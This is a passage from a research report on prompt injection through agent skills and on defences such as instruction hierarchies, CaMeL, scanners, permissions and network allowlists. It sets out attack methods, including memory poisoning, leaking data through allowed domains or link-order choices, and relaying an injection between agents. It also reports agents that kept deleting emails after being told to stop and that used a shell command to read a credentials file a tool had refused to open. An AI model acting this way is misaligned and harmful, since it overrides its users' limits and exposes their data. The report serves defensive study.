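Excluding his own tests, Monperrus counted 48 outside requests, none of which included both the version code and a real name. Eleven included the code but no real name, although another of his tables gives the number as ten. One other request, from the crawler of the Chinese search company Baidu, included the name "claude" without the code. Monperrus suggests that the crawler might run on Claude, but a single word is weak evidence for that.

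Most of the named visitors were web crawlers, programs that collect pages for search engines or AI companies. Monperrus describes OpenAI's GPTBot as having executed the instructions, because it requested the address with the version code. But GPTBot left the name blank or sent the placeholder from the page unchanged. A simple crawler would do the same if it followed an address in the text without understanding the instructions. Monperrus interprets the visits from ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, this way, and the same explanation could apply to GPTBot.

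The imitation system message produced six of the partial responses, the imitation tool calls three, and the ordinary explanation two. These numbers can't show which wording worked best because they are small, a few crawlers made several of the requests, and the results don't include how many visitors saw each version. The log also omits agents that read a page and ignored the instruction, so 11 out of 48 isn't a compliance rate.

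The experiment ended early after an unknown person reported the hidden text to the website's hosting company as a breach of its rules. Monperrus objected that the text did no harm beyond recording a visit. Field research on this subject is difficult because a harmless test can look like a real attack to the hosting company, and a test that warns its visitors no longer measures how they normally behave.

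### What the cases reveal about frequency and cause

Case reports can prove that people publish such texts and document the reasons they offer, but can't show how common the texts are, partly because unusual ones are easier to find. The Alibaba Cloud text replaced the expected answer with thousands of bytes of English, jqwik's message appeared out of place in a log, and TrapDoor's files triggered GitHub's warning about hidden characters. An invoice skill with one plausible registration step would not stand out in these ways.

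Compliance is even harder to observe, because the evidence is in agents' session records, on users' computers and with whoever runs the receiving server. Cornelißen advises users of Alibaba Cloud's tool to search session transcripts, command histories and network logs for traces of the prompt, then check whether the agent read local files or sent anything afterwards. If few users make these checks, the absence of confirmed leaks doesn't mean that leaks are rare. In one case Cornelißen mentions, the security-testing framework ARTEX had marked its tools' output as untrusted, but the model carried out an injected command anyway. The case involved running a command rather than disclosing data, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as purely a laboratory result.

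None of these cases includes a rerun of the session without the persuasive passage, so even if a leak were confirmed, its cause would be uncertain. The cause is hardest to establish for ClawSwarm and the Church of Molt, because joining is the declared purpose of the skill and the owner may have wanted the agent to join.

The texts that appealed to identity or membership mostly asked for names, descriptions and participation. TrapDoor and Alibaba Cloud, which sought secrets or details of the user's computer, presented their requests as security procedures. So far, then, the documented attempts to obtain the most sensitive data have relied on the apparent needs of the task rather than on the agent's independence. Seven cases chosen for their interest are too few to establish a rule, and ClawSwarm's operator could have asked for more in a later briefing.

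## Tests of separating instructions from data

Instruction-data separation is any design that prevents text that an agent reads as data from controlling its actions. Complete separation would make skills useless, since an agent has to follow them to do its work.

A narrower, workable aim is to let a skill specify how to do a task, but not which data the agent sends out or where. Under that rule, the invoice skill could still set the column order but could not add a remote service to the list of recipients.

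Current skills don't separate instructions from data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that nothing checks whether the body of a SKILL.md file matches its short description or stays within it. *SkillGuard* (2026) adds that agents often have no dedicated program to govern what a skill's text can do after the model loads it. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which a skill may state what it needs but the owner's policy decides which actions the agent may take. But even carefully granted permission to use the network doesn't determine who may receive a customer's address. Researchers have tried to solve that problem in the model, the prompt and the surrounding software.

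### Training models to rank instructions by source

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources, usually with the developer's system text above the user and the user above tool outputs. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines it by which instruction prevails when two conflict, and treats the separation of instructions from data as a related property.

Wallace and colleagues proposed the first training method in 2024. They generated artificial conflicts between sources at three levels and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-level source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and treats violations at the top of the ranking as more severe than those at the bottom.

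Training makes a model more likely to follow the priority ranking of instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request, so that an unsafe request overrides the system's constraint. Tests may also overstate how well agents follow the ranking. According to *IH-Benchmark*, one of the broader earlier tests supplied ready-made tool calls and outputs, so the models never chose a tool in a working environment.

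Ranking has a more basic limit with skills, because it only helps when instructions conflict. The bookkeeper asked for an invoice and said nothing about registration, so the step the skill adds doesn't conflict with the request. A model that ranked instructions perfectly could still carry it out. An explicit rule against sending customer details to new recipients would create a conflict, and the model should then follow the bookkeeper over the skill. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results support stating such rules, since requiring approval sharply reduced the unauthorised messages their agents sent.

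It is also unclear where a skill belongs in the ranking. Because a stranger wrote it, it should arguably rank lowest. But OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model to follow any skill that matches the task, which gives the stranger's text some of the system's authority.

### Marking untrusted text

Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so the model can tell where the text came from. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to remind the model of its real task. Both are easy to add and need no retraining.

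Neither marking the text nor repeating the user's request suits a skill well. Marking a skill "do not follow this" defeats its purpose, while "follow this with care" leaves the decision to the model. Repeating the user's request for an invoice would do little to discourage the model from taking a step presented as part of invoicing.

These methods also look weaker when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and more than 95% of the time against both spotlighting and sandwiching.

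Attackers can benefit from adapting their injections without unusual resources. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a few attempts to improve an injection, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. They tested ten defences on five models. When the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack from a fixed test set, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only one of them, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also resisted the adapted attacks.

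Ma and colleagues also sorted the users' requests by how much they left open. Some specified the action and all its details. Others named the action but left details, such as an amount, for the agent to find in a document. Attacks succeeded much more often in the vaguest group, where the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. A skill also makes ordinary requests more open-ended, since the bookkeeper names the result and leaves the steps to SKILL.md.

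### Six restrictive designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that can do less. They describe six designs, guided by the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects.

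| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Affect the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
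| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Change a value that the planning model handles without seeing |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses tool-less models to read text | Change the contents that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the action chosen before the removal |

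One of their examples is an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails the information to the accounts department. In a naive version, instructions in a malicious file could make the agent collect other files and email them to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file wrongly accepted as an invoice, but that file can't affect what happens to the others.

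A skill from a stranger is also untrusted text, so under a strict reading of the principle, an agent could take no consequential action after opening SKILL.md. It would have to finish its plan before reading the skill, or hand the skill to a model without tools. CaMeL, the best-known system built on these ideas, can do both.

### CaMeL applied to the invoice

Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning", 2025) combines the dual-model and program-writing designs and records where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL's parts. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model processes outside text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call.

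Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL against attacks in tool outputs, such as emails and web pages, so using it with a skill takes some adaptation. Suppose the bookkeeper's software treats SKILL.md as outside text, and the bookkeeper asks the agent to format an invoice and email it to the customer. The planning model might write this program:

```
record  = read_customer("Hartley Ltd")
skill   = read_file("SKILL.md")
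layout  = ask_reader("List the columns and tax lines", skill)
invoice = fill_invoice(record, layout)
send_email(record.email, invoice)
```

The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The interpreter opens the customer's record and the skill, and stores both as variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
2. The reading model receives the skill's text and returns a list of columns and tax lines. The registration step might persuade this model completely, but the model can't contact the remote service or add a line to the program.
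3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The customer's details come from the firm's records, and only the firm and the customer may read them. The invoice combines those details with the skill's layout, so the interpreter records both sources for it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. The address came from the firm's own records and belongs to someone who may read the invoice, so the policy allows the email.

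The tags are necessary because a fixed program can still send data to the wrong place. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a program that uses the reading model to find Bob's email address in a group chat, then sends a message to that address. Anyone who can post in the chat could supply a false address without changing the program. A policy can block the message because the tags show that the address came from an untrusted source.

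Used this way, CaMeL achieves the narrower aim, since the skill influences the layout but not the recipients. However, the skill can supply only what the planning model specified in advance. A skill that describes an unfamiliar procedure, with its own tools and order of steps, would lose much of its value.

If the owner instead trusted the skill and showed it to the planning model, the model could write the registration step into the program as a legitimate part of the plan. Only a policy that already specified who may receive customer details could then stop the leak.

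### Security and task success with CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They tested systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for files. For each model, they ran 949 tasks with injected instructions, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL protecting each agent separately.

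| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before the output exists. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

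On this fixed benchmark, CaMeL looks like a poor tradeoff for the strongest models, since it lowered task success by 13 points to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero as general resistance, because large-scale testing has found adaptive attacks that work on every frontier model examined.

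They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so they tested the fixed program but not the checks on recipients. For a skill the owner has chosen to trust, those checks would matter more than the fixed program.

Other papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of their tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security gap between CaMeL and PromptArmor may amount to two attacks, but the gap in task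 success is far too large to be due to chance.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL fixes the possible steps of a task, but hostile text can still change the wording of an email that the program was going to send anyway, or affect which branch the program takes. For example, if the planning model wrote one step for overdue accounts and another for the rest, a false date in a document could trigger the wrong step.

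Passing work between agents creates a larger gap in protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system of three agents, all protected by CaMeL. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details, and hid an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their programs, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to the outsider.

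The researchers prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass results on in their requests, then some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their remedy splits each request into a written instruction that can't contain tool outputs and a set of variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. This reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero and lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

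CaMeL also depends on its policies, and somebody has to write them. Nikolaou and colleagues note that a CaMeL policy judges one tool call at a time, as it happens, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible steps and checks the map before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

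At every point on every possible path (**AG**), the program may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from an untrusted source. When a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model the offending path and asks for a new program. Because the method simplifies loops, it can block some safe programs.

A similar rule for customer details would stop the invoice skill's registration step. It would also stop an honest invoicing service whose address appears only in its skill, until the bookkeeper approved the address. Tracking where a value came from can show that a stranger supplied the recipient's address, but not whether the recipient is honest.

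### Claude Code's memory and the system prompt

Developers can also separate sources by changing where text enters the prompt. Researchers at Cisco found that Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which models treat as the most authoritative part, so anyone who could write to those files could give the model instructions with the highest authority.

In Cisco's demonstration, a code package's installation script overwrote Claude Code's memory files and changed its settings. The agent then followed a harmless test instruction on every prompt. In a second test, the poisoned agent recommended storing an access key directly in a project's source code and gave no security warning. The attack was mixed, because ordinary code planted the text that influenced the agent, and it produced bad advice rather than a leak.

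Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem because memory no longer has the same authority as the core instructions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, which a Cisco researcher wrote, describes the change more narrowly, as reducing the specific path Cisco had found. Giving memory less authority doesn't stop the model from treating it as true. A false entry that names a backup address, like the one planted in OpenClaw, contains no instruction, so it might work just as well with less authority.

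Anthropic also told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This position is normal in computer security, because a script with a user's full permissions can already do great damage. But it means that Claude Code doesn't treat a memory written by a package's script as untrusted. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues more generally that a control in one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a model trained to distrust web pages isn't necessarily trained to distrust its own memory.

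### Injection rates in system cards

Developers publish safety documents called system cards with new models, including figures on how well the models resist prompt injection. These figures have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites Claude Opus 5's July 2026 card, which reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

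OpenAI's results are similar, but they also show a risk for anyone who installs packages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks placed directly in the chat, but failed more often against those that arrived through tools or outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

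How often attacks on a model succeed depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports, from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment produced no successes. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Neither test involved a skill that the owner had told the agent to follow.

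### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

Even a very low rate can produce a leak if the agent meets hostile text often enough. If each exposure has an independent probability *p* of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds in 1% of exposures, the chance of at least one success in 200 exposures is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An agent that read one hostile text every working day would reach 200 exposures in less than a year.

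| Leak rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 50 exposures | 200 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

A test with no successful attacks doesn't establish that an agent belongs in the bottom row. If the true rate were 2.3%, a run of 129 independent trials would have a one in twenty chance of showing no successes. Anthropic's earlier result of no successes in 720 attempts is stronger evidence, but a true rate of about 0.4% would also produce that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, 200 exposures would give a 55% chance of at least one leak.

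Real exposures aren't fully independent, so the formula tends to overstate the risk to one agent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independence would predict about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts succeed mostly in the weaker ones. Even so, the single-attempt rate greatly understates the risk from repeated attempts.

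Whether the outcomes are independent matters less to an attacker who publishes a skill for thousands of people. If 10,000 agents load it and each has a 1% chance of leaking, the attacker can expect about 100 leaks either way, without needing to know in advance which agents will fail.

A model's answer may change over repeated attempts, but a policy enforced outside the model gives the same answer on the 200th attempt as on the first, if the rule is right and the software applies it. One such policy is a ban on sending customer details to unapproved addresses. When such a system fails, developers can usually find the cause. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every attack that got past CaMeL used the gap between agents, and none succeeded after the researchers closed it.

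## Tests of package review, permissions and network limits

Even after a text has persuaded an agent, permissions limit what the agent can open or do, and network limits restrict where it can send data. Package review comes earlier and is meant to keep malicious skills from reaching users. Researchers have measured review in more detail than the other controls, and most of the scanners they tested either missed many malicious skills or flagged many harmless ones.

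### What scanners examine

Code scanners look for known malware and suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Koc and colleagues note that VirusTotal, for example, doesn't detect whether a skill requests more authority than it needs. Similarly, simpler scanners can find a line that sends data out but can't determine whether the user would want that.

Model-based scanners use a language model to read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether the actions fit its stated purpose. This means they can catch a harmful sentence in a skill that contains no code. But legitimate skills also install programs, run commands and ask for access keys, so these scanners raise more false alarms.

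Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found that 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 by all three. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review labelled malicious, 50 were not flagged by any of the three.

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced a scanner called SCS, which uses program analysis, a way of tracing how data moves through a program. A language model first translates each instruction in SKILL.md into statements from a short, fixed list of operations, such as reading a file or sending data. For the invoice skill, the result might look like this:

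```
record = read_file("customers/hartley.txt")
http_post("https://invoice-service.example", record)
```

SCS then combines these statements with any bundled scripts into a single map of the skill's data flows. For each piece of data, it records how trustworthy the source is, how sensitive the data is and which operations produced it. SCS applies fixed rules to find dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a network request. The language model mostly translates instructions, but it also decides whether an apparent attempt to override the agent's controls is real. In a test on 400 instruction steps, five models each translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps correctly.

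SCS could follow the customer's record from the first line to the second, but it would raise an alarm only if it classified the record as sensitive. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SCS may miss sensitive data stored under an uninformative name.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Two other studies used different test sets. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners and its own system, which also runs each skill in a sandbox, on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the other Wang groups) tested scanners on skills from three sources that were not used to train its own text classifiers.

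| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Cisco, without a model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SCS, average of five models | 95.2% | about 24% |
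| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, without a model | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, with a small model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their system, with sandbox runs | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, without a model | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Zhao and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for SCS, but their accuracy and detection figures imply about 24%.

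Run without a model, Cisco's scanner caught 2.5%, 35.6% or 91% of malicious skills, depending on the test. The tests used different samples and rules for counting a detection, so these rates are not directly comparable. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a detection, while Wang and colleagues counted only high or critical findings and gave the scanner only the main instruction text.

Text attacks are harder to catch than code attacks. In tests by Guo and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but 74.8% of text attacks. Cisco's scanner without a model caught only 18.7% of text attacks, while Sentry's model-based scanner caught 97.6%. The study's text category includes skills whose instructions make an agent install malware, so these rates don't specifically measure how well scanners detect text that persuades an agent to disclose data.

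Detection rates can mislead because they depend on the choice of sample. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sites, because most of them delivered recognisable malware. It caught only three of the 18 that stole data in other ways.

The text classifier by Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the test skills came from the same sources as its training data, and 62.4% when they came from new sources. It still caught nearly all the malicious skills, so it seems to flag writing that differs from its training data, whether or not the skill is malicious.

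Running the skill in a sandbox seems to help most. Truong-Le and colleagues gave the same language models different amounts of evidence. With only the skill's contents, their system caught 68% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 35% of benign ones. Adding a record of a sandbox run raised detection to 79% and cut false alarms to 8%. Adding code-scanner findings as well raised detection to 85%. The agent in the sandbox skipped dangerous steps but recorded the actions it was asked to take, so an attack didn't have to succeed to leave evidence. The 8% is five of 60 benign skills, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

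Attackers can also design skills to evade scanners, so all these detection rates may be too favourable.

### Why most alarms are false

A worked example shows how strongly the rarity of malicious skills affects a scanner's alarms. The survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills covered 98,380 in total. Suppose a hypothetical scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

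- It catches 0.95 × 157, or about 149 malicious skills.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 98,223, or about 4,911 other skills.
- It raises about 5,060 alarms in total, of which 149 (about 3%) are right.

In general, if a share *p* of skills is malicious and the scanner has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table applies three of the measured pairs of rates to the same 98,380 skills, assuming that the rates would hold there and that the 157 were the only malicious ones.

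| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Other skills flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (95% and 5%) | 149 | 4,911 | 3% |
| Sentry, with a model | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 133 | 8,185 | 1.6% |
| VirusTotal | 34 | 98 | 26% |

VirusTotal's alarms are the most likely to be right, but at these rates it would miss 123 of the 157 malicious skills. A scanner that caught 95% of malicious skills could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of the rest before more than half its alarms were false.

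Real results are similar. In the survey, Liu and colleagues confirmed 3.7% of the candidates from their first search. They also compared scanners that never ran the skills, and report that at most 1.1% of the best one's alarms were correct.

SCS did better on ClawHub, where reviewers confirmed 627 of its 2,473 candidates (25%) as malicious. Malicious skills were about six times as common in that snapshot. SCS also flagged only about 3% of the other skills, compared with the 24% implied by its benchmark. The benchmark's benign skills included some of the most installed skills on ClawHub, which may do more things that look risky.

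Scanners are still useful for narrowing a search. The hypothetical scanner would let reviewers skip about 95% of the registry, and a skill it passed would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being malicious. If a second check had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about 37% of the skills that failed both would be malicious. A second scanner that looked for the same patterns as the first would probably help less.

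A user deciding whether to install one skill can easily dismiss a warning that is wrong 97% of the time. Even human reviewers may not be able to settle every case, because a file such as ClawSwarm's contains little evidence of what its operator intends.

### Access, secrets and pinned versions

Permissions have to operate outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only more text in the model's input, whereas a permission system could have blocked the deletions.

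Per-task access gives the agent only what the current job needs. Besides Progent, researchers have built several systems for this, including SkillScope, which works out the privileges a skill needs for a particular task. The invoice agent might get read access to only one customer's record in the folder. This would greatly reduce the possible loss, but it wouldn't prevent the leak in the example, because the skill requests the same details that are needed for the invoice.

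Limits on access also have to cover every route to the data. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, by the security vendor PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name). Antigravity's normal file reader refused to open a protected credentials file. The model then identified a shell command that could print the file and that the restriction didn't cover. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a request. This is often helpful, but it can bypass a refusal that the user meant to apply to the whole action.

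Secrets such as passwords and access keys can stay outside the context window. The surrounding software stores the key, the model requests an action by name, and the software adds the key when it contacts the approved service. A persuaded agent then can't copy the key into a message. The payload-less skills, which made agents send out environment variables, would have exposed no keys if the owner had stored them this way. But an attacker might still persuade the agent to misuse the service the key unlocks. For keys that a coding agent has to see, Willison recommends test accounts with strict spending limits.

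Customer details are harder to hide because the agent often needs to read them. CaMeL can keep these details from the planning model, though a reading model may still process them.

Pinning a version means installing one exact copy of a package, usually identified by its hash, and refusing changes until someone reviews them. Pinning would have protected users who chose a harmless early version of the skills.sh skills that attackers later altered. It would also prevent an attacker who took over an abandoned repository from replacing a skill's contents unnoticed. One of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found exposed to such a takeover had more than 1,000 recorded installs.

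Pinning doesn't help if the first version is malicious or if the skill fetches new instructions from a server, as ClawSwarm does. Pinning can also delay security fixes.

### Human approval

Approval prompts let a person block an agent's action before it happens. They work only if the person reads the request and understands what it would do, and studies suggest that both conditions often fail.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users see more problems and approve more requests. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported,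 but people seem unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore permanently allow actions that the user approved only out of impatience.

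Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action separately, and a second had a model review actions. A third set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information.

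The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with separate approval and 14.5 points lower than with the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

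This group saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for those who approved everything separately, so prompt fatigue can't easily explain the result. But the three designs differed in several ways, and Yan did not isolate the cause. The unrequested actions also came from the simulated agent itself, with no attacker trying to disguise them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt didn't show what approval would allow. Some reports had both problems. An unclear prompt can mislead even an attentive user. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

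These reports are about uninformative prompts rather than deliberate deception, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. If the invoice agent asks to "register the invoice", it repeats the skill's description of the step. A better prompt would come from the software around the agent and show the exact recipient and data. The bookkeeper could then see that a customer's address was about to go to an unfamiliar service, though not whether that service was trustworthy.

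Users could also approve a whole plan at the start. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to interrupt them less often. Approving the plan would suit the invoice task if it named each recipient and the software blocked any others. A plan that listed only "prepare and register invoice" would not show users who would receive the data.

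Narrower permissions may also help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested Conleash, a system that reuses an approval only within stated limits. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with Conleash as with the ordinary interface. Some wrote rules allowing email only to addresses at one company, which is close to what the bookkeeper needs.

### Allowed destinations

A network limit, like Hardy's capabilities, can block a transfer without anyone judging the skill's text. The owner lists the destinations the agent may contact, such as the firm's mail server and accounting provider, and software outside the model blocks connections to all others.

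The main weakness of network limits is that an approved service may accept data from anyone. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, limited outgoing traffic by default to a list of domains that included Anthropic's own service. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could supply a key for their own Anthropic account, have the agent upload the user's files to that account and collect them later.

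Willison has collected similar cases. Antigravity's default list of allowed domains included a public service that lets anyone create an address and record the requests sent to it. Superhuman, an email program, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts forms, so malicious instructions in one email could make its assistant submit the contents of other emails to an attacker's form. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and received customer data there. These demonstrations show that data can leak through allowed domains, but not how often attackers use this method.

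A list of approved domains is therefore safest when each service on it can deliver data only to known people. Otherwise, the owner also has to restrict which account the agent uses and what it may upload. The same applies to email, since an approved mail server can send a message to any address.

Data can also leave after the agent has finished. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. When the user opened the message, an image in it could load from an outside server, and the image's address could carry private data to that server even though the message itself stayed in the user's inbox.

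### Anthropic's fetch rule

Anthropic uses a narrower network limit for the tool that lets Claude open web pages, to block attacks that put private data in a web address. Willison explains that Claude can visit only exact addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. Software enforces this rule, so Claude cannot open an address it composed itself, even if an attacker has persuaded it to try.

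In July 2026, Willison described a loophole that Ayush Paul had found. The tool also accepted links from pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with many links and gave Claude a false reason to follow them in an order that depended on what it knew about the user. Claude never composed an address, but its choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. In principle, each choice among *n* links can convey up to log₂ *n* bits, so a long enough series of permitted visits can leak almost any information.

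Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links from fetched pages. This makes browsing less useful, because Claude can't simply follow a reference from one page to the next.

The rule would block the invoice skill's request if the agent used this tool, since the address came from SKILL.md rather than the user or a search. It wouldn't cover a request made through a shell command or another tool. Developers can also weaken such a rule by accident. Anthropic's 2025 version for developers accepted any address in a user message, and Willison points out that many applications insert outside text into those messages.

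### The controls applied to the invoice

The entries below follow from how each control works, not from a test on such a skill.

| Control | What it would stop | What it would miss | Cost to the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanner | A version of the skill with known malware or a suspicious script | A registration step written only as text | Some false alarms |
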